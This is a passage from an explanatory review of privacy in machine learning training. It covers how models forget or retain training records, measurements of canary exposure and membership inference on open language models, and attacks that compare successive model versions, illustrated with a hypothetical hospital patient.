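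Eichin and colleagues also found that other training data kept eroding the model's memory of passages that occurred more than five times, so these passages apparently survived because training kept restoring them. Memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer underwent almost no such erosion on average. A rare passage can therefore last without being repeated, although most probably don't. The researchers chose their rare passages because the finished model could still recite them, and they examined only 32 passages of each kind in each model.

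### Why the newest data are usually most exposed

If a model forgets earlier examples, the most recent ones are at greater privacy risk. Jagielski and colleagues suggested that developers focus their protection on the examples a model saw last, and use measurements like theirs to decide how many examples to include.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how the timing of insertions affects memorisation in much larger language models. They inserted book passages, made-up biographies and test questions, up to 256 times each, into the training data of billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. This is stronger evidence of forgetting than the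 C4 experiment, because the insertions produced clear memorisation that could then be lost.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. They also found that models with 8 billion parameters memorised the same inserted texts less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. A hospital that trains a model on each month's records as they arrive has little control over the order. The December patients' records come last, so they get no protection from later training until the new year, while Anna's record has been gaining it since February.

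However, the latest data aren't always the most exposed. In the experiments reported in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters to classify questions from bank customers. They planted canaries containing four-digit codes, each of which appeared eight times in the first, middle or last fifth of training. The maximum exposure was 13.29. The median exposures at the end were:

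| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling towards zero (cosine decay) | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, a typical early code ranked about 780th out of 10,000, and a typical late code ranked first. With a falling learning rate, a typical early code ranked about 23rd and a typical late code about 4,000th. The late codes were presumably hard to detect because the model had barely learned them, while the early ones survived because later steps were too small to erase them. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the ImageNet run when its learning rate dropped.

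The researchers chose the two training recipes for their task performance, so the recipes may have differed in other ways. But the reversal also appeared in four models that handle images and text, for which the researchers gave both schedules the same peak learning rate.

If the hospital restarted a schedule like this every month, records used at the beginning of December might be easier to detect than those used at the end. This is an extrapolation, because the OpenAI experiments covered only a single decay.

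### How much fine-tuned models remember

The exposure of the newest data depends on how much a model memorises in the first place. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the finished models with the text that preceded each one and checked whether the models completed it correctly. The models were not later trained on other data, so the results show the risk before any forgetting.

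The four models, each with one or two billion parameters, differed greatly in how many of the details they revealed. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B revealed 88.1% at ten appearances. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing up to ten appearances, but 61.7% at 50. VaultGemma 1B revealed 45.8% at 50. Its developers had pretrained it with differential privacy, but that guarantee did not cover data added later.

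Most of the experiments used different addresses and numbers at each repeat count, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 at every count. On average, the model revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. A different choice of secrets is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

Developers can't rely on these counts as thresholds. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), an attack on Llama 3.2 1B recovered 33.5% of phone numbers that had appeared only once in the fine-tuning data. The figure for Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 44.8%, rising above 94% for numbers that had appeared five times. Noor and colleagues extracted very little from the same Llama model at low counts, so training details must matter as well as the number of appearances.

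*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shares several of those details. The researchers split each dataset in half, fine-tuned one model on each half, and used each model as a reference for the other. One dataset consisted of clinical cases, to which they attached invented patient identifiers. After fine-tuning, they removed the case description and tested whether the model could give the diagnosis from the identifier alone.

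Memorisation kept rising after the models stopped improving on new data, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. It was greater with small datasets and high learning rates. A hospital that stops training as soon as its network stops improving would avoid much of this memorisation, but not all of it. Stopping early helped least with rare details that are hard to predict from the rest of a record, and Anna's unusual case could contain such details.

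The difficulty of the task also affected how much the models memorised. In one test, they had to produce a code number for each job applicant. When a simple rule determined the number from the applicant's file, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing, but they memorised the numbers when the rule was too complicated to learn.

Repetition may matter less for the memorisation of details that appear only in the input. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names were irrelevant to the task. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. The model memorised the very frequent names in document headers only when the researchers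 raised the learning rate about tenfold.

But the count of extractions included any generated name that matched one in the dataset. By that measure, the model already produced 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards. Many of the matches were therefore probably common names that the model would have guessed anyway, which would weaken any link with repetition.

### How the choice of canary affects the result

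Canaries let experimenters control the secret, when it appears and how often it is repeated, but small design choices can greatly change the result. When the OpenAI researchers left the four-digit code visible in the customer's question as well as in the required answer, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question. When they blanked out the code in the question, so that the model had to recall it, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

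A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 when some canaries appeared more often. Wei and colleagues found little interference between their inserted texts, but they compared different kinds of text, such as book passages and biographies. The OpenAI canaries all had the same format, so training on the frequent ones may have raised the exposure of the rest.

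The rate at which a model forgets one kind of canary may not apply to hospital records. Unlike a random code, Anna's record shares many features with other patients' records, and training on later patients' records may reinforce some of those features and overwrite others.

A successful extraction isn't always evidence of memorisation. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed 1,000 sequences from a language model's training data, and the model could still reproduce a significant number of them word for word. Presumably it had learned them from similar text or could predict them from general patterns. This is why Jagielski and colleagues always compared their model with a matching one trained without the planted examples.

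A failed attack does not prove that a model no longer holds the information. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under invented usernames and then asked a model with 8 billion parameters which of ten personal descriptions belonged to a given user. It did little better than chance. When they gave it a description and asked it to choose the username instead, it was correct up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

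## Forgetting in the training runs of open language models

Most commercial developers don't disclose what data their language models trained on or in what order, so outsiders can't check whether a model has forgotten a document from early in training. A few developers publish the weights, the data, the order of the data and checkpoints saved during training. With models such as OLMo and Pythia, researchers can find out exactly when a model trained on a document and rerun part of the training with different documents.

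Attacks on open models still reveal little about forgetting. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models about two-thirds of the way through training, comparing text the models had already trained on with text that came later. The data were in random order, so the two groups differed only in whether the models had trained on them yet. Six attacks that did not use reference models distinguished the groups no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The models may have forgotten the earlier text or never memorised it, or the attacks may have been too weak to detect what the models retained.

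Comparing different stages of training can also mislead. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on data from OLMo 2's pretraining, from its mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and from the post-training that turned it into an assistant. One of the best attacks compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its average AUC was 0.59 for pretraining data, 0.78 for mid-training data and 0.67 for post-training data. Forgetting could explain the rise from pretraining to mid-training, because the mid-training data are more recent, but not the fall for post-training data, which are more recent still. Shi and colleagues attribute the mid-training peak to the type of data, because that set included school maths problems that were much easier to detect than other text.

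### The twin experiment on OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing at random which documents a model trained on. They reran the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero. Because a random seed fixes the order of the data, they could start from the same checkpoint as the Allen Institute and train on the same text in the same order, replacing only 0.2% of it with their own documents. This made the institute's official run a closely matched comparison for the new model.

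The documents were mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues sorted them into 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how predictable the model found them before mid-training. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose chosen document was inserted once. The researchers had searched all of the model's earlier training data and found no passages of 40 words or more in common with these pairs.

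If L is the average log-probability per token that a model gives a document d, the document's gain is

gain(d) = L(d, model with insertions) − L(d, official model),

and the effect of training on a document is the average, over all pairs, of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner).

The held-out partners are needed because the new model also improved on documents that neither model had trained on. It improved by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms) on held-out arXiv papers, and by only 0.023 nats more on inserted ones. Since 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, the model had presumably become better at arXiv papers in general. Comparing the two models on inserted papers alone would mostly have measured this general improvement.

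The effect averaged 0.0221 nats per token over the 4,832 pairs, so a single exposure made each token of a document about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

### Why the final model appears to have forgotten nothing

Banaei and colleagues looked for forgetting in the finished model by plotting this effect against the step at which the model trained on each document. The line was nearly flat, rising by 0.00036 nats per token per 1,000 steps. Documents from early in the stage were about as detectable as those from near the end, even after some 45 billion more tokens of training, which suggests that the model had forgotten nothing.

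The checkpoints contradict this. Both runs saved a checkpoint about every 1,000 steps, 24 in all, and the researchers scored every document at each one. A document's effect stayed at zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and later decayed. After training on the document, the model saw the same data as the other model, apart from other insertions, so the decline means later training was overwriting the trace of the document.

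| When the document went in | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The falling learning rate explains most of this pattern. The rate was 92% of its starting value at step 2,000 and about 8% at step 22,000. Early documents therefore left a strong trace that faded over most of the 23,852 training steps, while late documents left a weak trace that had little time to fade. These differences nearly cancel, so the final model contains about as much evidence for early documents as for late ones. The average over all pairs is 0.0221, so documents from the middle of the stage must have ended with a somewhat stronger trace than those at either end.

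Across all documents, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. A thousand steps is about 2 billion tokens. The three figures cover different sets of documents, because only documents from the first half of the stage had 12,000 steps left after them. The first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 steps later on average, when some of the effect had already faded. The true peaks were therefore higher than the measured ones, and the true surviving shares were smaller.

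In the OpenAI canary experiments, too, a falling learning rate can preserve early data and leave late data weakly learned. But Wei and colleagues found no sign that their final models had memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. One possible reason is that their tests were less sensitive. They checked whether a model could complete a text, or ranked it above alternatives, whereas the twin design can detect a 2% change in token probabilities by averaging over thousands of pairs. Wei and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, with at least 75 billion tokens of training after the early texts.

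Wei and colleagues' advice to put sensitive data early may therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule. Banaei and colleagues warn against assuming that the flat line they found would hold under other schedules. They studied a single model and added the checkpoint analysis after fixing their original plan. They also couldn't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of a document's position in the data.

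If the hospital lowered its learning rate steadily from January to December, Anna's record might be about as detectable at the end of the year as a December patient's, even though most of its original trace would be gone. Someone with a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on her record would find a much stronger trace. For early documents in OLMo 2, the trace in such a checkpoint was almost five times as strong as in the final model.

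### One document or a collection

Although the average effect was clear, Banaei and colleagues could not identify most individual documents. Their attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The difference within a pair averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so many held-out documents scored higher than many inserted ones.

Averaging over several pairs cancels much of the variation. The effect divided by its standard deviation is d = 0.71. To detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed is about

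n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²,

where 1.64 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the detection rate. This gives the 13 pairs that Banaei and colleagues report. If the only reference is the public checkpoint from before mid-training, d falls to 0.27 and the test needs 87 pairs.

The held-out documents must be of the same kind as the suspected ones. When the researchers tested 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, using StackExchange posts as the held-out documents, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't have corrected the error, because the model had improved on arXiv papers in general.

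Some individual documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers at a 1% false-positive rate. The average effect was about the same for both, but the scores of arXiv papers varied more. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% with a single threshold, and from 16.5% to 31.4% with separate ones. A real attacker would do worse, since the attack caught less than 3% with the public checkpoint as the reference, even with separate thresholds.

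### Repetition and post-training

Repetition made single documents easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. At 32 copies it was 0.726 nats per token, which roughly doubles the probability of each token. The attack detected 6% of papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The last figure is imprecise, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and a single held-out paper set the threshold. The average effect of four copies was nearly as strong when they were close together (0.076) as when they were spread across the stage (0.080).

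If a text is repeated often enough in the training data, an attacker can detect that it was used without needing a reference model. Wei and colleagues ran four attacks without reference models on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58 for texts inserted once, between 0.72 and 0.94 for texts inserted 16 times, and at least 0.98 for texts inserted 64 times. Repeated passes over the data have a similar effect. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model either once on a full dataset or twice on half of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. The AUC of their strong attack was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two.

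Banaei and colleagues also put both their models through the official post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The average effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 90% after preference optimisation, and was 89% at the end. The trace therefore partly recovered without further training on the documents. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, so 74% of the original advantage over chance remained.

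Post-training changed the results for individual documents much more than these averages suggest. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. The AUC dropped from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts but rose slightly for arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737. A developer who releases only the assistant version of a model can't rely on post-training to hide what the model learned earlier, but an audit of the earlier version won't show which documents are most exposed in the released one.

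### Traces of training order

Because models tend to forget older data, their weights carry information about the order of their training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether one model derives from another in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. (A palimpsest is a parchment with earlier writing still faintly visible under later writing.) Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of her model. If it is, it should give slightly higher probabilities to text that came late in her training run. An independently trained model should not show this pattern, because she shuffled her data at random.

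She takes a sample of n training texts, notes where each came in the run, and obtains the log-probability that the suspect model gives each one. She can also subtract the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same text. This subtraction cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. She then ranks the texts by position and by the resulting score, and computes the Spearman correlation ρ between the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

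For an independent model, the statistic

t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution, the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. From it she can calculate a p-value, the probability that an independent model would show at least as strong a correlation by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 texts, t is about 1 and the p-value is 0.16, which proves nothing. With the same correlation and a million texts, t is about 10 and the p-value is around 10⁻²³.

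Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that others had derived from Pythia and OLMo, mostly by fine-tuning. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the six, all small Pythia descendants, had p-values above 10⁻⁵ and had become much worse at predicting the original training data. One widely used Pythia model also appears to be mislabelled. It was trained on the deduplicated data according to its documentation, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

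Training on the same data again in a new order doesn't necessarily erase a model's traces of the old order. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass, and the order of that pass was still detectable (p < 10⁻¹⁰). It was also detectable in a later version that trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens (p < 10⁻⁴). Small models that made ten passes over a set of short stories, reshuffled each time, kept traces of many, but not all, of the earlier orders.

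The near-flat line in OLMo 2's mid-training is consistent with these results, because it also sloped slightly towards later documents and Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the much longer pretraining stage. Their evidence comes from very large numbers of texts. A correlation of 0.01 means that a text's position accounts for only about 0.01% of the variation in the rankings, which makes the correlation almost useless for judging any one text. The person running the test also needs the training order, which is public for only a few models.

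An observer with access to a model's internal activations may be able to tell when it learned individual facts. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another, replacing each name with a random string. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell people in the first set from people in the last. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time about people left out of its training. After the model had trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, which did not reward keeping the sets distinct, a newly trained classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

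To train such a classifier, the observer has to know when the model learned some of the facts. If something similar worked on the hospital's network, a person who had its weights and knew some patients' admission dates might be able to estimate when others were admitted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only language models, and trained each one on data about thousands of people per stage.

### Is membership inference a realistic threat?

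Some researchers think studies like these exaggerate the danger. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference is a weak threat in realistic conditions, and that developers who use differential privacy to prevent it often sacrifice accuracy for little benefit. Their review covers attacks on classifiers, such as the hospital's network, and leaves language models to future work.

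They set five conditions for a real threat. The attack must be able to reveal something sensitive that the attacker didn't already know. The model mustn't be badly overfitted, meaning its accuracy on training data can be at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data. It must also be good enough to deploy, with an accuracy within 5% of the best available. When only 10% of the candidate records are from the training data, at least 95% of the records the attack flags must be from it. Finally, the attack mustn't need too much computation, which generally rules out training several extra models.

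Jebreel and colleagues applied the last four conditions to 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations met the standard for reliability, and none met all four conditions. LiRA, for instance, was reliable on several sets of photographs, but the models it attacked were much less accurate than the best available, and the attack needed dozens of extra models.

This is good evidence that the published experiments were unrealistic, but weaker evidence that the attacks would fail under realistic conditions. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers didn't report enough to judge overfitting. Most of the others used overfitted models, and those results don't show how the same attacks would do against models that are less overfitted. The cost condition may also be too strict for some attacks, since an attacker can reuse one set of reference models to test many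 records.

The OLMo 2 experiment is a fairer test in some ways, because it used an official training recipe and most of the documents appeared only once. If a share p of the candidates are members, an attack that catches a share T of them with a false-positive rate F has a precision of

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

When p is 10%, T must be at least 171 times F to reach 95% precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, even an attack that identified every member would reach only 92% precision. The table applies the formula to the OLMo 2 results and to an attack from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which targeted GPT-2, an older language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text.

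| Target | Members caught | False positives | Precision if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, one exposure | 3.8% | 1% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, one exposure, noise-adjusted score | 8.8% | 1% | 49% |
| OLMo 2, one exposure, noise-adjusted score | 2.94% | 0.1% | 77% |
| OLMo 2, StackExchange posts, one exposure | 52.0% | 1% | 85% |
| OLMo 2, arXiv papers, eight exposures | 79% | 1% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 66.3% | 1% | 88% |
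| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 14.0% | 0.1% | 94% |

These results support Jebreel and colleagues in the case of a single document that a large model trained on once. Even with a better reference than any real attacker could obtain, the attack would have been wrong about most of the documents it flagged as training data at a 1% false-positive rate. Hayes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 128 reference models per attack. The AUC of their attacks stayed below 0.7 for every language model that trained on its data once.

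The argument is less convincing for repeated documents and fine-tuned models. The attack on GPT-2 falls just short of the 95% standard and doesn't require the attacker to train a reference model. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on a small set of records may be closer to this case than to pretraining.

The 95% standard is also debatable. Jebreel and colleagues chose it because a person can plausibly deny a less certain accusation. But they also describe a privacy threat as a significant change in what an attacker believes. An attack with 77% precision would raise a 10% suspicion to 77%, and an insurer might act on that without proof.

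Their condition about sensitive information is harder for the attacker to meet. To test Anna's record, the attacker must already have most of it, and a complete admission record would show that she had been in hospital. The attack would reveal something new only if the attacker had reconstructed her details from another source, such as her family doctor's notes, and didn't know whether she had been admitted. Jebreel and colleagues also argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, somebody else with the same details could be the real member. This uncertainty protects patients with common conditions better than Anna, whose case was unusual.

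Their review doesn't consider collections, for which the evidence is much stronger. If 10% of candidate collections were in the training data and the test has to detect 80% of those with 95% precision, it can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the rest. The formula for the number of pairs then gives about 24 pairs instead of 13, provided that the reference is nearly perfect and the held-out documents are comparable. A publisher or a prolific author could supply that many documents. If all the documents are by or about one person, such as years of posts under one name, testing the collection also tests whether the model trained on that person's data.

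## What an observer learns by comparing successive model versions

Forgetting changes only the newest version of a model. If a research partner copied the hospital's network at the end of January, Anna's record will be as easy to detect in that copy in December as it was in January, or easier if attacks have improved.

The partner can also compare it with the previous December's copy to isolate the effect of January's records. The ordinary guarantee of DP-SGD still applies here, but the proofs that later training protects earlier records don't, because they require the intermediate models to stay hidden.

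### Recovering the newest records from two averages

The simplest case is an average that the hospital updates. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, use it to introduce their attacks. (Jagielski was also the first author of the planted-example study, which is a separate paper.) Suppose the hospital publishes the mean age of its first n − t patients, μ₀, and later the mean age of all n patients, μ₁. Multiplying each mean by its number of patients gives two totals, and the difference between them belongs to the newest t patients. So

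mean of the last t = (nμ₁ − (n − t)μ₀) / t.

Suppose n is 10,000, t is 10, and the mean rises from 52.00 to 52.02. The ages sum to 519,480 before the update and 520,200 after it, so the ten new patients have a mean age of 72. Each has a weight of 1/10,000 in the published mean but 1/10 in the recovered one, a thousandfold increase. Errors in the published figures grow by about the same factor. If the hospital rounded both means to the nearest tenth of a year, the recovered mean could be wrong by decades.

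A single average, such as a mean age, seldom identifies anybody, but averages of many measurements can. With one release, membership inference works well only if there are far more measurements per record than records. With two releases, there only have to be far more measurements per record than new records. Jagielski and colleagues proved bounds for Gaussian data. For a million records, ten of them new, with 1,000 measurements each, no attack that uses only the final mean is right more than about 54% of the time. A simple attack that uses the means from both releases is right at least 88% of the time.

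### Early attacks on model updates

Early attacks recovered a good deal about the new records used in an update, even though an observer can't read those records directly by subtracting one neural network from another. Jagielski and colleagues describe how Salem and colleagues (2020) queried a model before and after an update and reconstructed the labels and features of the new records. The method suited small updates and worked only when the operator trained on the new records alone.

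In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) searched for text that had become more probable after a model was updated. Their differential score for a phrase is the sum of the increases in each word's probability from the old model to the new one. The search builds phrases word by word and keeps the highest-scoring beginnings, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the new data contain.

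In one test, the old model was trained on about 20 million words of Reddit comments, and the new one on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. A search that compared the two models, starting from the word "Turkey", ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. The same search on the new model alone didn't rank it in the top 10,000.

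The search also gave a high score to a phrase that never occurred in the messages, "Partition of northern Israel". The phrase reveals what the new data were about, which may be sensitive for an organisation, but it doesn't expose any one person's words. Jagielski and colleagues point out that these experiments can't distinguish a privacy leak from a model adapting to a new subject.

An attacker doesn't always need to have saved the old version. When an organisation fine-tunes a public model on private data, the public model is the earlier version, and anyone can download it. If the hospital fine-tuned an open language model on its discharge letters and then released the result, every recipient could compare it with the original.

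### The update game

Jagielski and colleagues extended the membership game to models that are updated. A learner trains a model f₀ on an initial dataset and then updates it k times, each time with a new batch. The attacker can query every version and has to guess whether a record was in one of the update batches and, if so, which one.

With a single update, the attacker has two scores for a record z, such as its loss before and after. There are two ways to combine them:

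ScoreDiff = ℓ(z, f₁) − ℓ(z, f₀)

ScoreRatio = (ℓ(z, f₁) + c) / (ℓ(z, f₀) + c)

Here ℓ is the score, and the small constant c keeps the ratio stable when the earlier score is close to zero.

In the hospital example, the network gave Anna's return a probability of about 0.10 before January, a loss of 2.30, and 0.95 afterwards, a loss of 0.05. For a patient with a broken wrist who was never in the data, the loss might go from 0.05 to 0.04. An observer with only the January network would see almost the same loss for both patients, but one who also had the earlier network would see that Anna's loss fell by 2.25 and the other patient's by 0.01.

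Whether the ratio or the difference between a point's losses before and after an update works better as a score depends on how the model learns. One gradient step on the squared distance to a new point shrinks that point's loss by a fixed ratio, while a step on the distance itself shrinks it by a fixed amount. In the experiments with real models, the ratio usually worked better, but not always.

Both scores rely on detailed outputs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if the attacker learns only whether each version classifies a record correctly, access to the older version doesn't make the best attack more accurate. The proof assumes that the older version does equally well on members and non-members of the update, and that the newer version does better on members. Returning only labels would therefore block this kind of comparison, although attackers have other methods for models that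 do so.

The largest gain came on Fashion-MNIST, with a simple classifier trained on 1,000 images and updated with ten more. The best attack on the updated model alone was right 52% of the time, and the best attack on both versions was right 79% of the time. With 320 new images, accuracy using both versions fell to 70%. Attacks that used plain losses, without LiRA's reference models, reached at most 72% with the smallest update. On other datasets, they reached 68% for CIFAR-10 photographs, 63% for film reviews and 58% for shopping records.

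In a test where half of the candidates were members, one attack on the Fashion-MNIST classifier with a stricter threshold caught 24% of members, and 86% of the images it flagged were members. Members of a small update make up a smaller share of the candidates. If only ten of 1,000 candidates were in the update, the attack would flag two or three members and about 39 non-members.

An observer who compares versions can also learn when a record was added. After eight updates to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack correctly guessed both whether a record was in the training data and which batch it came from 38% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. If a hospital updates its model each month with that month's admissions, knowing a patient's batch gives the month they were admitted.

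### Which updates reveal most

A sudden change in the data can make an update riskier. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to tell animals from vehicles, then changed which animals and vehicles were in the training data. In a hard version of the test, the update replaced cats with birds and aeroplanes with cars. When the model trained only on the new photographs, the ratio attack's accuracy rose from 56% for the mildest change to 69% for the most abrupt one. The non-members came from the same changed mixture, so the attack wasn't simply recognising new kinds of photograph. The researchers suggest that a model has to fit the new examples closely when what it has already learned doesn't help.

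The evidence is less clear for changes the old model could handle, such as replacing cats with dogs and cars with lorries. In those cases, the attack's accuracy fell from 69% to 56% as the change became more abrupt. The danger therefore seems to come from data the old model predicts badly. The first patients with an unfamiliar disease might be more exposed than Anna, whose influenza was unusual but whose diagnosis was not.

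Privacy risk also depends on whether the model is updated on the new batch alone, as in continual learning, or on all the data collected so far. For small updates, training on the new batch alone was generally riskier. As the CIFAR-10 update grew from 250 photographs to 8,000, the attack's accuracy fell by ten percentage points for models trained on only the new data but by only two for models trained on all the data, so training on all the data became riskier. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this reversal to the higher learning rate they used when training on all the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of data.

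Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found a similar difference in language models. They planted a five-word canary whose highest possible differential score is 5. It scored 3.04 when they retrained the model from scratch on the old data plus the canary, and between 3.25 and 3.56 when they continued training the old model on new data. Doubling the amount of ordinary text in a full retraining left the score almost unchanged. An operator therefore can't rely on a large update to hide a few sensitive records.

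### Why only one transition matters

These attacks combine scores by rules of thumb. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) instead derives the best possible attack on a sequence of averages and adapts it to gradient descent. In its game, T batches of n records arrive, and after each batch the operator releases the mean of all the data so far. With probability one half, a canary replaces one record in batch τ. The attacker knows the canary and τ, sees every release, and guesses whether the canary was included.

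The attack uses a likelihood ratio, as LiRA does. It divides the probability of the whole sequence of releases with the canary by its probability without the canary. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate detects the canary more often.

The probability of a sequence is a product with one factor for each release, given the releases before it. The likelihood ratio splits in the same way, and every factor except one equals 1. Before step τ, the canary hasn't arrived, so its later presence makes no difference. After step τ, the canary affects the next mean only through the previous mean, which the attacker has already seen. The new batch follows the same distribution in both cases. The ratio therefore reduces to

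LR = p(μ_τ | μ_{τ−1}, canary present) / p(μ_τ | μ_{τ−1}, canary absent).

Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. An observer can compute the mean of batch τ exactly from the means just before and just after the insertion, as τμ_τ − (τ − 1)μ_{τ−1}, the same subtraction as in the example of the patients' ages. The other releases add no evidence about the canary.

For the same reason, the attack doesn't weaken as more versions appear. A canary m standard deviations from the average record shifts the mean of its own batch of n records by m/√n times that mean's standard deviation. In the final release, which pools all nT records from T batches, the shift is only m/√(nT). For batches of ten and a canary five standard deviations out, the paper's formulas give a true-positive rate of about 22% at 1% false positives, whether one version follows or a hundred. An attacker with only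 the final mean would detect the canary about 3% of the time after ten batches and 1.5% after a hundred.

Changes in the data at other steps also cancel out, provided the attacker knows the distribution of batch τ. If the canary appears in several batches and the attacker knows which, the attacker can add the logarithms of the separate ratios. A replay buffer that replayed Anna's record every month could therefore give a snapshot observer new evidence each time.

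Gradient descent has the same structure if each set of weights depends only on the previous set and the new batch. The attacker takes the change in the weights between two versions and subtracts the change that typical data would have caused. If the canary was in the batch, the remainder tends to point in the same direction as the canary's update. The test measures how closely the two align, discounting directions in which updates normally vary a lot.

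This version of the attack requires the model's weights, knowledge of the training procedure and some reference data. It also assumes that the average gradient of a batch is roughly Gaussian. An attacker who can only query the model can instead compare the canary's loss before and after step τ. The isolation property fails if the attacker lacks the model version from just before the insertion, or if the training algorithm carries over information about earlier gradients, as many common ones do.

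When the property holds, the attack can be very strong. Michel and colleagues trained a classifier on public Fashion-MNIST images and then made ten updates of 64 private images each. Without added noise, the attack on the weights had an AUC close to 1, while comparing the losses of the first and last versions gave about 0.80. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the AUC of the attack on the weights fell to 0.60. The canary, the image the attack tried to detect, had the most unusual gradient in a pool of candidates, so a typical image would be harder to detect.

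### Auditing DP-SGD with a sequence of versions

An auditor can use such attacks to test a differential privacy guarantee. For any attack on an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure,

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate),

so measured error rates give a lower limit on ε. The auditor plants the canary, and therefore knows when it went in.

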